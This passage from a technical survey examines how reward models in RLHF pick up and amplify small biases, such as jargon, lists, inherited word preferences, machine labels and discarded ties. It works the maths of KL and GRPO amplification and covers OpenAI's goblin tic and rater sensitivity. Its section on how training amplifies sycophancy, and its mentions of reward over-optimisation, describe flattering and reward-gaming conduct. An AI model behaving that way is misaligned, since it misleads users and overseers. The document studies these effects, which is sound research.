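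The paper concludes that reliance on shortcuts develops during training. That seems likely, but measurements taken before training would be uninformative in any case, because a reward model's last layer normally starts with random values. The result doesn't show that the models learned shortcuts before they learned quality. The paper also acknowledges that the rules may have removed something useful along with the formatting.

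### Preferences inherited from pretraining

When the preference labels contain little information about a feature, a reward model's score may reflect what the underlying language model had already learned from its training text.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (words, parts of words and symbols) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "freedom".

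The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. This tendency was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the tendency was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. They suspect that the probabilities the language models assign to words influenced the scores. People rarely notice how common the words in a text are, at least within ordinary limits, so word frequency is a good candidate for a feature that reward models weigh and raters do not. But raters may well slightly prefer common words because they are easier to read, and nobody asked them about these answers. Single words are also very different from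 the responses that reward models normally score.

In a follow-up experiment that tested inheritance directly, reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model on identical data with identical settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma version did, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The original language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any reward training.

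The gap between the two reward models was widest early in training, narrowed over about the first third, and then stayed the same. In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even with that many pairs, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. A pair of models from another developer still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, which may be because their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model.

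Both models learned from the same labels, so at most one of them can have the weights that those labels support. Inheritance therefore moves reward models away from their raters, but not in a fixed direction. A reward model overshoots when the original language model already leaned towards a feature, and undershoots when it leaned away. Inheritance should also matter least for the features that appear most often in the preference data. Length differs in almost every pair, so training on the labels has many more chances to override the language model's initial leaning on length than on a rare word.

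### Labels made by machines

A reward model can also depart from human raters because it learned from something else. The Skywork preference data, which underlies much of the evidence on matched pairs, is a case in point. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who or what labelled each part of it:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Listed labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
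| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People |

The last entry is doubtful. The Skywork developers used WildGuardMix's training set, and *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that GPT-4 checked those responses. As an audit, people labelled a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the question. The Skywork developers then labelled the pairs by rule, preferring refusals for harmful requests and compliance for harmless ones. So nobody compared the two responses in these pairs, and the human share of the dataset is closer to 9% than 17%. Even in HelpSteer2, people rated each response on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the label marks the response with the higher helpfulness rating.

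How often jargon and lists won in this dataset therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's scores. When new raters rejected jargon in most rewritten pairs, they may not have been reversing any earlier human preference. The reward models may score jargon highly because they accurately learned to reproduce ArmoRM's scores.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested ArmoRM on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed. ArmoRM preferred the list in 50.5% of pairs, so it was indifferent. Yet in data labelled mostly by ArmoRM, responses with lists were preferred 65.5% of the time, and reward models trained on that data preferred lists in 89.5% of rewritten pairs. Perhaps the responses with lists were better in other ways that ArmoRM rewarded, and the models trained on its labels learned to reward lists as a proxy for quality. The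 comparison is loose, though, because the two tests used different prompts and different ways of removing lists, and other labellers contributed a quarter of the data.

Machine labels can also lack the disagreements from which a reward model learns that a preference is weak. ArmoRM gives a response the same score every time, so its labels never contradict its ordering, and a model that has learned that ordering can keep reducing the loss by widening every gap. The Magpie pairs add to this because each consists of the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of five for the same prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, these two are about twice as far apart on average as two random responses, and a weak feature that predicts the higher score in 55% of random pairs would predict it in about 60% of the selected ones.

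Both effects exaggerate real quality along with everything else, so they mostly stretch the scale of the scores, and a developer can compensate by raising the KL weight λ. Label errors that correlate with a feature do more serious harm. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) explains this using the gradient of the training loss, which must be zero at the minimum. At the weights that describe human preferences, the gradient is zero for human labels but generally not for a language model's, so training on the model's labels moves the weights elsewhere. The judge must be right on average, and its mistakes must also be unrelated to the features in the score.

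They often are related. Zhang and colleagues compared the formatting of preferred and rejected responses in Chatbot Arena, where people voted, and AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 did:

| Responses containing | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |

Human raters and GPT-4 both favored bold text and lists, but GPT-4 favored them more. The two sets of votes cover different responses, so part of the difference could come from the language models that wrote them. A reward model trained on GPT-4's votes would match its labels by rewarding bold text heavily, but it would overshoot human preferences. Training on labels from language models is common. Another widely used collection of 700,000 pairs got more than half its labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according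 to Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

### How few labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on how much data it takes to give a reward model a bias. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4's ratings, kept pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point, and deleted every pair containing the format under study. To this they added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were the same except for the format, always labelling the formatted version as preferred. After training, they tested each reward model on 200 such pairs:

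| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Those pairs were enough to move bold text from a slight lead to winning seven times out of eight.

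Every label that bore on the format favoured it, so the labels supported a credit of any size, and a reward model that always ranked the formatted version first would have matched them. The result therefore doesn't show a faint signal becoming a strong preference. The added pairs were also unusually informative, because the two versions differed in nothing else that could explain the label. The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a preference from very little data. Human comparisons could have the same effect if people are unanimous about some rare feature. A test for overshoot would add pairs in which the formatted version wins 55% of the time and check whether the credit exceeds 0.20.

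In the first row, the training data contained no bold text, but the model still scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of pairs, about two standard errors above an even split. If that isn't chance, the preference must have come from pretraining or from some related feature that remained in the data.

When the researchers left the formatted responses in, bold text won 89% of test pairs and lists won 92.5%. GPT-4 favored both only mildly in its UltraFeedback ratings. For example, 34.5% of the responses it preferred contain lists, compared with 27.9% of those it rejected. Win counts alone can't establish that the reward model exaggerated these preferences, however dramatic the difference looks, and the paper doesn't report the size of the score gaps.

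### Forced choices and discarded ties

Many interfaces require raters to choose even when they have no preference. If raters then guess at random, their answers shrink the differences the reward model learns rather than adding false ones.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work this out with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967. If d is the difference in value between responses A and B, then

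P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The number θ is at least 1 and measures how readily raters call a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the ordinary model returns. At θ = 3, two equally good responses tie half the time.

Now make raters choose, and suppose that they settle each tie with a coin flip. The ordinary reward model then learns a difference of

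d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned difference is too small. Near zero, the learned difference is the true difference multiplied by 4θ/(1 + θ)², which is 0.75 at θ = 3. Random guesses pull the choice rate towards 50%, which shrinks the score gap.

A developer who lets raters declare ties and then throws those pairs away gets a different result. The formulas for P(A preferred) and P(B preferred) give the log-odds among the comparisons that remain, and near zero these are the true difference multiplied by 2θ/(1 + θ), or 1.5 at θ = 3. Here are both procedures at that value:

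| True difference | Learned if ties are split at random | Learned if ties are discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 2.00 | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 4.00 | 3.51 | 5.05 |

Splitting ties shrinks small differences by a quarter and large ones by an eighth. Discarding ties enlarges small differences by half and large ones by a quarter. Discarding ties therefore causes true overshoot, and it exaggerates faint features more than obvious ones, which changing λ cannot undo. The size of the effect depends on θ, which the paper does not estimate from human ties. Few human datasets record ties, so its experiments used ties labelled by language models.

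Near-ties seem to be common. The paper prints examples from Anthropic's dataset, which other researchers had scored with ten reward models trained on the same data. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The dataset records the first as the winner. The ten models gave it an average lead of only 0.003, so together they rated the responses as nearly equal. But the standard deviation was 0.22, so a single model would typically have favored one response or the other by about as much as a 55% preference warrants. This oversensitivity comes from chance differences between training runs, and averaging several models removes most of it.

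Raters with no preference might choose whichever response is longer or looks more expert instead of guessing at random. If half of all comparisons are ties, and raters choose the longer response in 60% of those and split evenly on the rest, the longer response wins 55% of the time. A reward model that learns a credit of 0.20 for length from these labels has learned them correctly, and the bias comes from how the raters broke ties.

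Developers often discard close pairs to improve their data. Bai and colleagues did so, as did Zhang and colleagues, and the Skywork developers excluded HelpSteer2 pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness ratings.

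## How training enlarges a small bias

A reward model that gives technical words a credit of 0.20 affects people only once a policy trains on its scores. Training can then turn raters' faint preference into an obvious habit, even if the credit is correct. Raters see two responses at a time, and one extra technical word is unremarkable in a single pair. But someone who reads twenty responses from the finished model may find technical words in fifteen of them.

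The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and notes that identifying one takes repeated observations across comparable contexts. Raters who judge isolated pairs of responses therefore have little chance of recognising a tic, even if they can see every word of it.

### How far a feature can spread under a KL penalty

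Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) for the policy's probability. With a KL penalty of weight λ, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

subject to the policy's probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short solution, which attaches a multiplier μ to that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

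r(y) − λ [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + μ = 0

So log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/λ plus a constant, and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Now suppose that a feature adds a fixed bonus c to the score and is unrelated to everything else that affects it. Training then multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by exp(c/λ). A feature in 5% of responses has odds of 0.053. With a bonus of 0.20 and λ = 0.1, the factor is e², or 7.4, which raises the odds to 0.39 and the share of responses to 28%. Halving λ squares the factor, and the share reaches 74%. The same calculation for other values, always starting from 5%:

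| Bonus | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.20 | 6.0% | 28% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 8.8% | 95.5% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row involves no overshoot if raters choose the feature 55% of the time. Overshoot makes the spread much worse, because tripling the bonus cubes the factor.

A developer could keep the feature rare by choosing a large λ, but that would also limit the model's other improvements. Suppose accuracy has a credit of 1.39, which corresponds to raters choosing the accurate response 80% of the time, and half of the starting model's responses are accurate. At λ = 1, accuracy rises only to 80%. At λ = 0.3, it reaches 99%, and the feature with a bonus of 0.20 is still in only 9% of responses. Lowering λ to 0.1 can add at most one percentage point of accuracy, but it triples the share of responses with the feature. Once the strongly preferred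 features are in nearly every response, most of the remaining change is in the weakly preferred ones.

These figures describe the best possible policy, which real training only approximates because it may stop early and because a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately.

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising after its real improvement has stopped. Lambert describes a test in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy on the scores of one. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The test reveals errors specific to one reward model, such as giving a feature too much credit by chance. It would miss a bias that the raters share, because both models would have learned it and both scores would keep rising.

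### When the size of the bonus stops mattering

The size of the bonus matters in these calculations only because of the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to settle on one outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response, so if two responses would otherwise tie for the highest score, any bonus above zero makes the policy produce only the one that has it.

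Something similar happens in best-of-n selection, in which a developer draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. If 5% of responses have the feature and the responses are otherwise equal, the selected response has the feature whenever at least one of the n does. For n = 16 the probability is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

The bonus does not appear in this formula. A bonus of 0.001 produces the same result as a bonus of 10.

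Real responses differ in other ways, and those differences limit the effect. If they add normally distributed variation to the scores, the best of 16 has the feature this often:

| Standard deviation of the other differences | Selected responses with the feature |
|---|---|
| Zero | 56% |
| Half the bonus | 38% |
| Equal to the bonus | 19% |
| Five times the bonus | 7% |

A small bonus for a feature does little harm when the candidate responses vary a lot in quality, but it has a large effect when they are nearly equal. It affects simple factual questions more than difficult ones, because their answers are short and similar in quality.

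Best-of-n also has a limit, because it can only return responses that the starting model wrote. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's starting probability and the number of draws. With 16 draws, a feature found in one of every 1,000 responses can appear in at most 1.6% of the selected responses. The divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and according to Lambert it typically moves the policy much further.

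The other procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

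Suppose that two of eight responses have a feature with bonus c and all eight are otherwise equal. The group's average is then c/4 above the score of a plain response, and the standard deviation is 0.433c. The two featured responses get an advantage of

(c − c/4) / 0.433c = 1.73

and the other six get −0.58. Since c cancels, the advantage is 1.73 whether the scores differ by 0.02 or by 2. A rarer feature gets an even stronger push: if only one response in eight has it, the advantage is 2.65. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the scores are almost identical.)

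*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in reward, so the higher-scoring response gets 1 and the other gets −1. Counting wins over matched pairs is a poor way to measure how much credit a reward model gives a feature, but with groups of two it is a good guide to what the policy will learn.

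Raising the KL weight λ does little to fix this. In the group of eight, the advantages of a response with the feature and one without it differ by 2.31, however small the original bonus. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, treats a KL weight of 0.04 as large. At that weight, the factor is e^(2.31/0.04), or about e⁵⁸, which would put the feature in practically every response if nothing else distinguished them. Yet in the paper's experiments, a weight of 0.04 already held the policy back enough to reduce accuracy, so developers have a reason to keep λ low.

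Variation in quality also protects against this effect, but training can reduce that variation. Suppose the bonus is 0.20 and other differences have a standard deviation of 1. The featured responses get an average advantage of only about 0.15. If training makes the responses more alike and that standard deviation falls to 0.1, the advantage grows to about 1.1. Training then pushes the policy toward the feature about seven times as strongly, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

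*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which language-model agents were trained with a small extra reward for predictions. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, the extra reward could supply most of the variation, and normalisation scaled that variation up to full size. Changing the extra reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to the advantages, and training collapsed every time.

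Training can also enlarge small differences in human votes. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If one response in a group names an item that only one person out of 40 chose, and the other responses name nothing that anyone chose, that response gets the same advantage as if all 40 had chosen its item. The paper calls this a worst case. One model's training diverged under such rewards, but another trained without problems once the researchers controlled for length.

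*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary reward models. It compares GRPO with and without the division by the standard deviation, using scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Leaving out the division raised the policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. It also made the policy's answers slightly more varied. According to the paper, leaving out the division helps because dividing magnifies tiny, unreliable differences between scores. On mathematics problems, where the reward is either 1 or 0, the division made little difference.

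GPT-4o judged those win rates, and nobody measured whether any particular feature became more common. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that normalisation makes updates noisier where scores within a group barely differ, but that noise pushes the policy in different directions on different prompts, whereas a steady bonus for a feature always pushes it the same way. The win-rate experiment is good evidence that normalisation magnifies small differences, but only indirect evidence that it makes the policy regularly produce faint features. Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the key difference between versions.

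### A condition for sycophancy to grow

So far the feature has been unrelated to anything else in the response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* drops that assumption and derives a condition under which training makes any behaviour more common. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / Z

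where Z is the average of e^(r/λ), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. The behaviour spreads exactly when it goes together with high values of e^(r/λ). If a share p of the starting responses show it, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) among responses with the behaviour and m₀ is the average among the others. For the feature with a bonus of 0.20 at λ = 0.1, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.32. The change is 0.23, which again takes the feature from 5% to 28%. The factor p(1 − p) also implies that a model which almost never agrees with a false claim before training will change little.

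When λ is large, e^(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores:

change ≈ p(1 − p) × (average score with the behaviour − average score without it) / λ

This approximation can fail under stronger pressure, because the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores. For example, half the starting responses might agree with the user and score 1, while the other half correct the user and score 0, except for one correction in 1,000, which scores 5. The share of responses that agree then rises to 70% at λ = 1 but falls to 24% at λ = 0.5, where the corrections scoring 5 make up most of the responses.

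The theorem for best-of-n uses a power of the response's rank among the starting model's responses instead of e^(r/λ). Because the formula depends on rank rather than on the reward itself, the size of the bonus did not affect the calculation for 16 equal responses.

This can happen even when the reward model is accurate. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model matches their choices, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. The gap can also remain when the reward model makes small errors. If all the choice rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average log-odds is 0.20, the gap is guaranteed to be positive as long as the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

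The researchers tested how often the condition holds by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rates were similar across the three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

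The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so training should make sycophancy rarer on those prompts. The researchers checked this by applying best-of-n selection to another language model's responses. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A related model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

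The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, one to support the user and one to be accurate, so they probably also differed in warmth and length, and the researchers did not control for either. One of the printed examples asks for a favourite colour, and agreeing with the user's suggestion of blue is not really an error. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Raters can easily see whether a response agrees with the user, so sycophancy illustrates how training amplifies a preference, whether or not anyone perceives its cause.

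### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest public case of a small preference for certain words growing across a product's outputs. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

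The increase was much larger in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then let users choose among several personalities, and the one called Nerdy had instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes since GPT-5.2 for each personality, from OpenAI's chart:

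| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The instructions explain some of the playfulness, but they don't mention goblins. OpenAI looked for the cause by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave the responses with creature words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

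The comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the response. Responses that mentioned goblins were probably more playful overall, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. The 76.2% is also the share of datasets in which responses with the creature words scored higher, and doesn't measure how much higher. OpenAI describes the rewards as "particularly high" but published no figure for the bonus, so it's unclear whether the words spread because of a large bonus or a small one under strong optimization pressure.

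The case also doesn't show that human raters failed to perceive the words. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post describes only a reward signal for style and doesn't mention raters. Anybody would notice a phrase like "ovens are filthy little goblins", which one user reported. OpenAI's staff had overlooked that the reward signal gave such phrases higher scores, and the habit became obvious only after many responses.

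OpenAI applied the signal only under the Nerdy instructions, but as the words became more common in samples with those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. We would expect this if training had multiplied the probability of the words by a similar factor everywhere, instead of teaching the model to use them only when acting nerdy.

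Later training data probably reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This kind of reuse weakens the protection of a KL penalty, because the penalty measures distance only from the latest starting model. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of responses, its bonus is 0.20 and λ is 0.1. One round of training raises the word's share to 0.7%. If the next model starts from there and trains on the same signal, the share rises to 5%, and a third round raises it to 29%.

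OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired the personality, so OpenAI told the model in its Codex instructions not to mention them unless they were relevant.

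## How differences in rater sensitivity shape the reward model

A preference dataset usually combines the choices of many raters, and some of them notice things that others miss. Suppose that 10% of raters detect a feature and choose the response that has it 90% of the time, while the other 90% guess. Together they choose that response in

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 54%

of comparisons. A mild preference shared by every rater would produce the same figure. In both cases the reward model learns a credit of 0.16, the log-odds of 54%.

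In a second pool, 10% of raters detect a factual error and reject the flawed response 95% of the time. The rest miss the error and choose the flawed response 55% of the time because it reads more fluently. The flawed response then wins

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 50%

of comparisons. A calibrated reward model gives the two responses equal scores, although the raters who saw the error were almost unanimous.

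Records of which rater made each choice would distinguish the first, mixed pool from one where all raters share a mild preference. If each rater judged 20 such pairs, about 10% of raters in the mixed pool would choose the featured response at least 16 times. If every rater instead had a 54% chance of choosing it on each pair, only about 1.5% would do so. But the standard training loss does not depend on which rater supplied a label.

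A mixed pool can also make a reward model overestimate how often raters will choose a feature, if the model extends its score linearly. When the feature becomes more obvious to the raters who detect it but the rest still guess, the pool never chooses it more than 55% of the time. A reward model that adds 0.16 to the score for each unit of the feature would predict a choice rate of 83% at ten units.

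### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing writes the log-odds that raters choose one response over another as

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that people would find if they considered everything relevant. The sensitivity β determines how strongly that difference affects the choice, and η is a tendency to favor one response for other reasons, such as its position on the screen. When β is zero, the choices contain no information about which response is better.

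The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting the information it requires. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best strategy gives choice rates of this form with β = 1/κ. Comparisons that are hard to check therefore have a low β. The derivation covers choice rates in a given state of the evidence, and Xing assumes the same form describes choice rates overall.

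If two responses have a true difference of 0.2 and rater sensitivity (β) is 1, the log-odds of choosing the better response are 0.2, so raters choose it 55% of the time. A true difference of 2 with a β of 0.1 gives the same result. A reward model treats both comparisons as close, even though the true difference in the second is ten times as large.

More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, and Xing proves a general version of this. If η can differ from pair to pair, any set of true values can reproduce any choice rates exactly. Even with η fixed at zero, any true values that rank the responses in the order raters favour will fit the choice rates for some values of β.

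Low sensitivity also makes each label less informative, even when β is known. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so reducing sensitivity to a fifth requires 25 times as many labels. Raters who chose the better response 55% of the time would then choose it 51% of the time.

This complicates the choice of which comparisons to label. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues explain that under the Bradley–Terry model, pairs with nearly certain outcomes add little information, so it is better to label pairs that divide raters. But in Xing's model, raters may be divided because they have missed a large difference, in which case more labels from them would be almost useless.

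If β is the same in every comparison, it only rescales the scores. If it varies, the reward model can rank responses wrongly even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the settings that Xing checked, with all three comparisons equally common:

| Comparison | True difference | β | Raters choose the better response | Fitted model's prediction |
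|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. No scores fit all three rates exactly, because that would require raters to choose A over C 92% of the time. They chose it 60% of the time, because A's advantage over C is hard to see. B gets the highest score because raters easily see that it is better than C. If raters are more sensitive to formatting than to accuracy, a reward model could score well-formatted responses above more accurate ones in the same way.

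### Votes on chatbots and judgements of tilted bars

Xing looked for signs of varying sensitivity in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 15,001 votes on 32 language models after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. If each language model has a single score, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. The part of the log-odds that violated this rule made up 4.2% of their total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the rule held (p = 0.008).

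The departure is statistically significant by the usual standard but very small. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise, where a coin flip is one bit. Counting each tie as half a win for each side weakens the result to p = 0.06. The votes also combine many people and prompts. As Xing acknowledges, if one language model is better at code and another at poetry, differences in what people asked could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

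The second dataset measures sensitivity more directly. In an earlier experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. Xing fitted a curve to each person's choices and found slopes (β) from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold range. At the smallest difference, the least sensitive person would be right 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. Since information grows with β², a label from the most sensitive person can carry up to 36 times as much information as one from the least sensitive when the difference is very small.

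Those participants judged angles, and nobody knows whether RLHF raters differ as much in their sensitivity to jargon or factual errors. The sixfold range also reflects differences in attention and effort, as well as eyesight.

Response times contained information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that annotation companies release their timing data to help separate close comparisons from hidden differences. Timing may be less useful for errors that nobody notices, because a rater who has missed a wrong date has no reason to decide any faster than if the date were right.

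Looking at one bar for an extra second was also associated with a 0.91 increase in participants' log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step difference in angle. Looking longer might sway the choice, or people might look longer at a bar they are already about to choose.

### Estimating each rater's sensitivity

A reward model can include a separate sensitivity β for each rater. The probability that rater j chooses A over B is then the logistic function of

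β(j) × (score of A − score of B)

Liu and colleagues point out that a single sensitivity value per rater is too coarse, because a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. Some methods therefore let sensitivity vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that existing methods still set one sensitivity for a whole situation, regardless of which responses the rater sees.

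*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a person as having a separate sensitivity to each feature. People's first demonstrations to a robot reflect whatever they noticed, while later ones follow an instruction to attend to features they had neglected. The method assigns different sensitivities to the two sets of demonstrations, using values the researchers tuned on simulated feedback. Applied to text, this would let the model represent a rater who is highly sensitive to factual errors but barely notices vocabulary.

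In the pool with the hidden factual error, most raters lean towards the flawed response, so a single β for each of them would have to be negative, as if they preferred errors. Separate sensitivities to fluency and accuracy describe these raters better, because everybody notices fluency but most raters have zero sensitivity to accuracy.

Sensitivities need a fixed scale, because doubling every β and halving every score difference leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale for a reward made of several weighted parts by requiring the weights to add up to one. Such a convention makes it possible to compare raters, but it doesn't show whether a group that splits evenly has missed a difference or correctly found none.

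*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) had the same problem when one AI model answered questions and another criticised the answers. An answer that survived criticism could mean the question was easy or the critic had missed a real error. The researchers considered adding a separate parameter for the critic's ability but dropped it because the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

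Developers can measure each rater's sensitivity with calibration items, which are comparisons where the difference is already known, for instance because one response contains a planted error. A rater who rejects planted errors 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.94, and one who does so 55% of the time has log-odds of 0.20, so the first is about 15 times as sensitive to them. If raters like the first split evenly on a new pair, it probably contains no such error, whereas an even split among raters like the second gives almost no evidence either way.

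Related statistical models need a similar outside reference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preferences alone cannot separate a response's average reward from the spread around it. Labels showing whether the response meets each of two fixed standards can separate them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses shared criteria to put a language model's judgements of different queries on one scale. Sorting raters into hidden groups from their choices alone is risky because different mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can be impossible to tell apart, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) warns.

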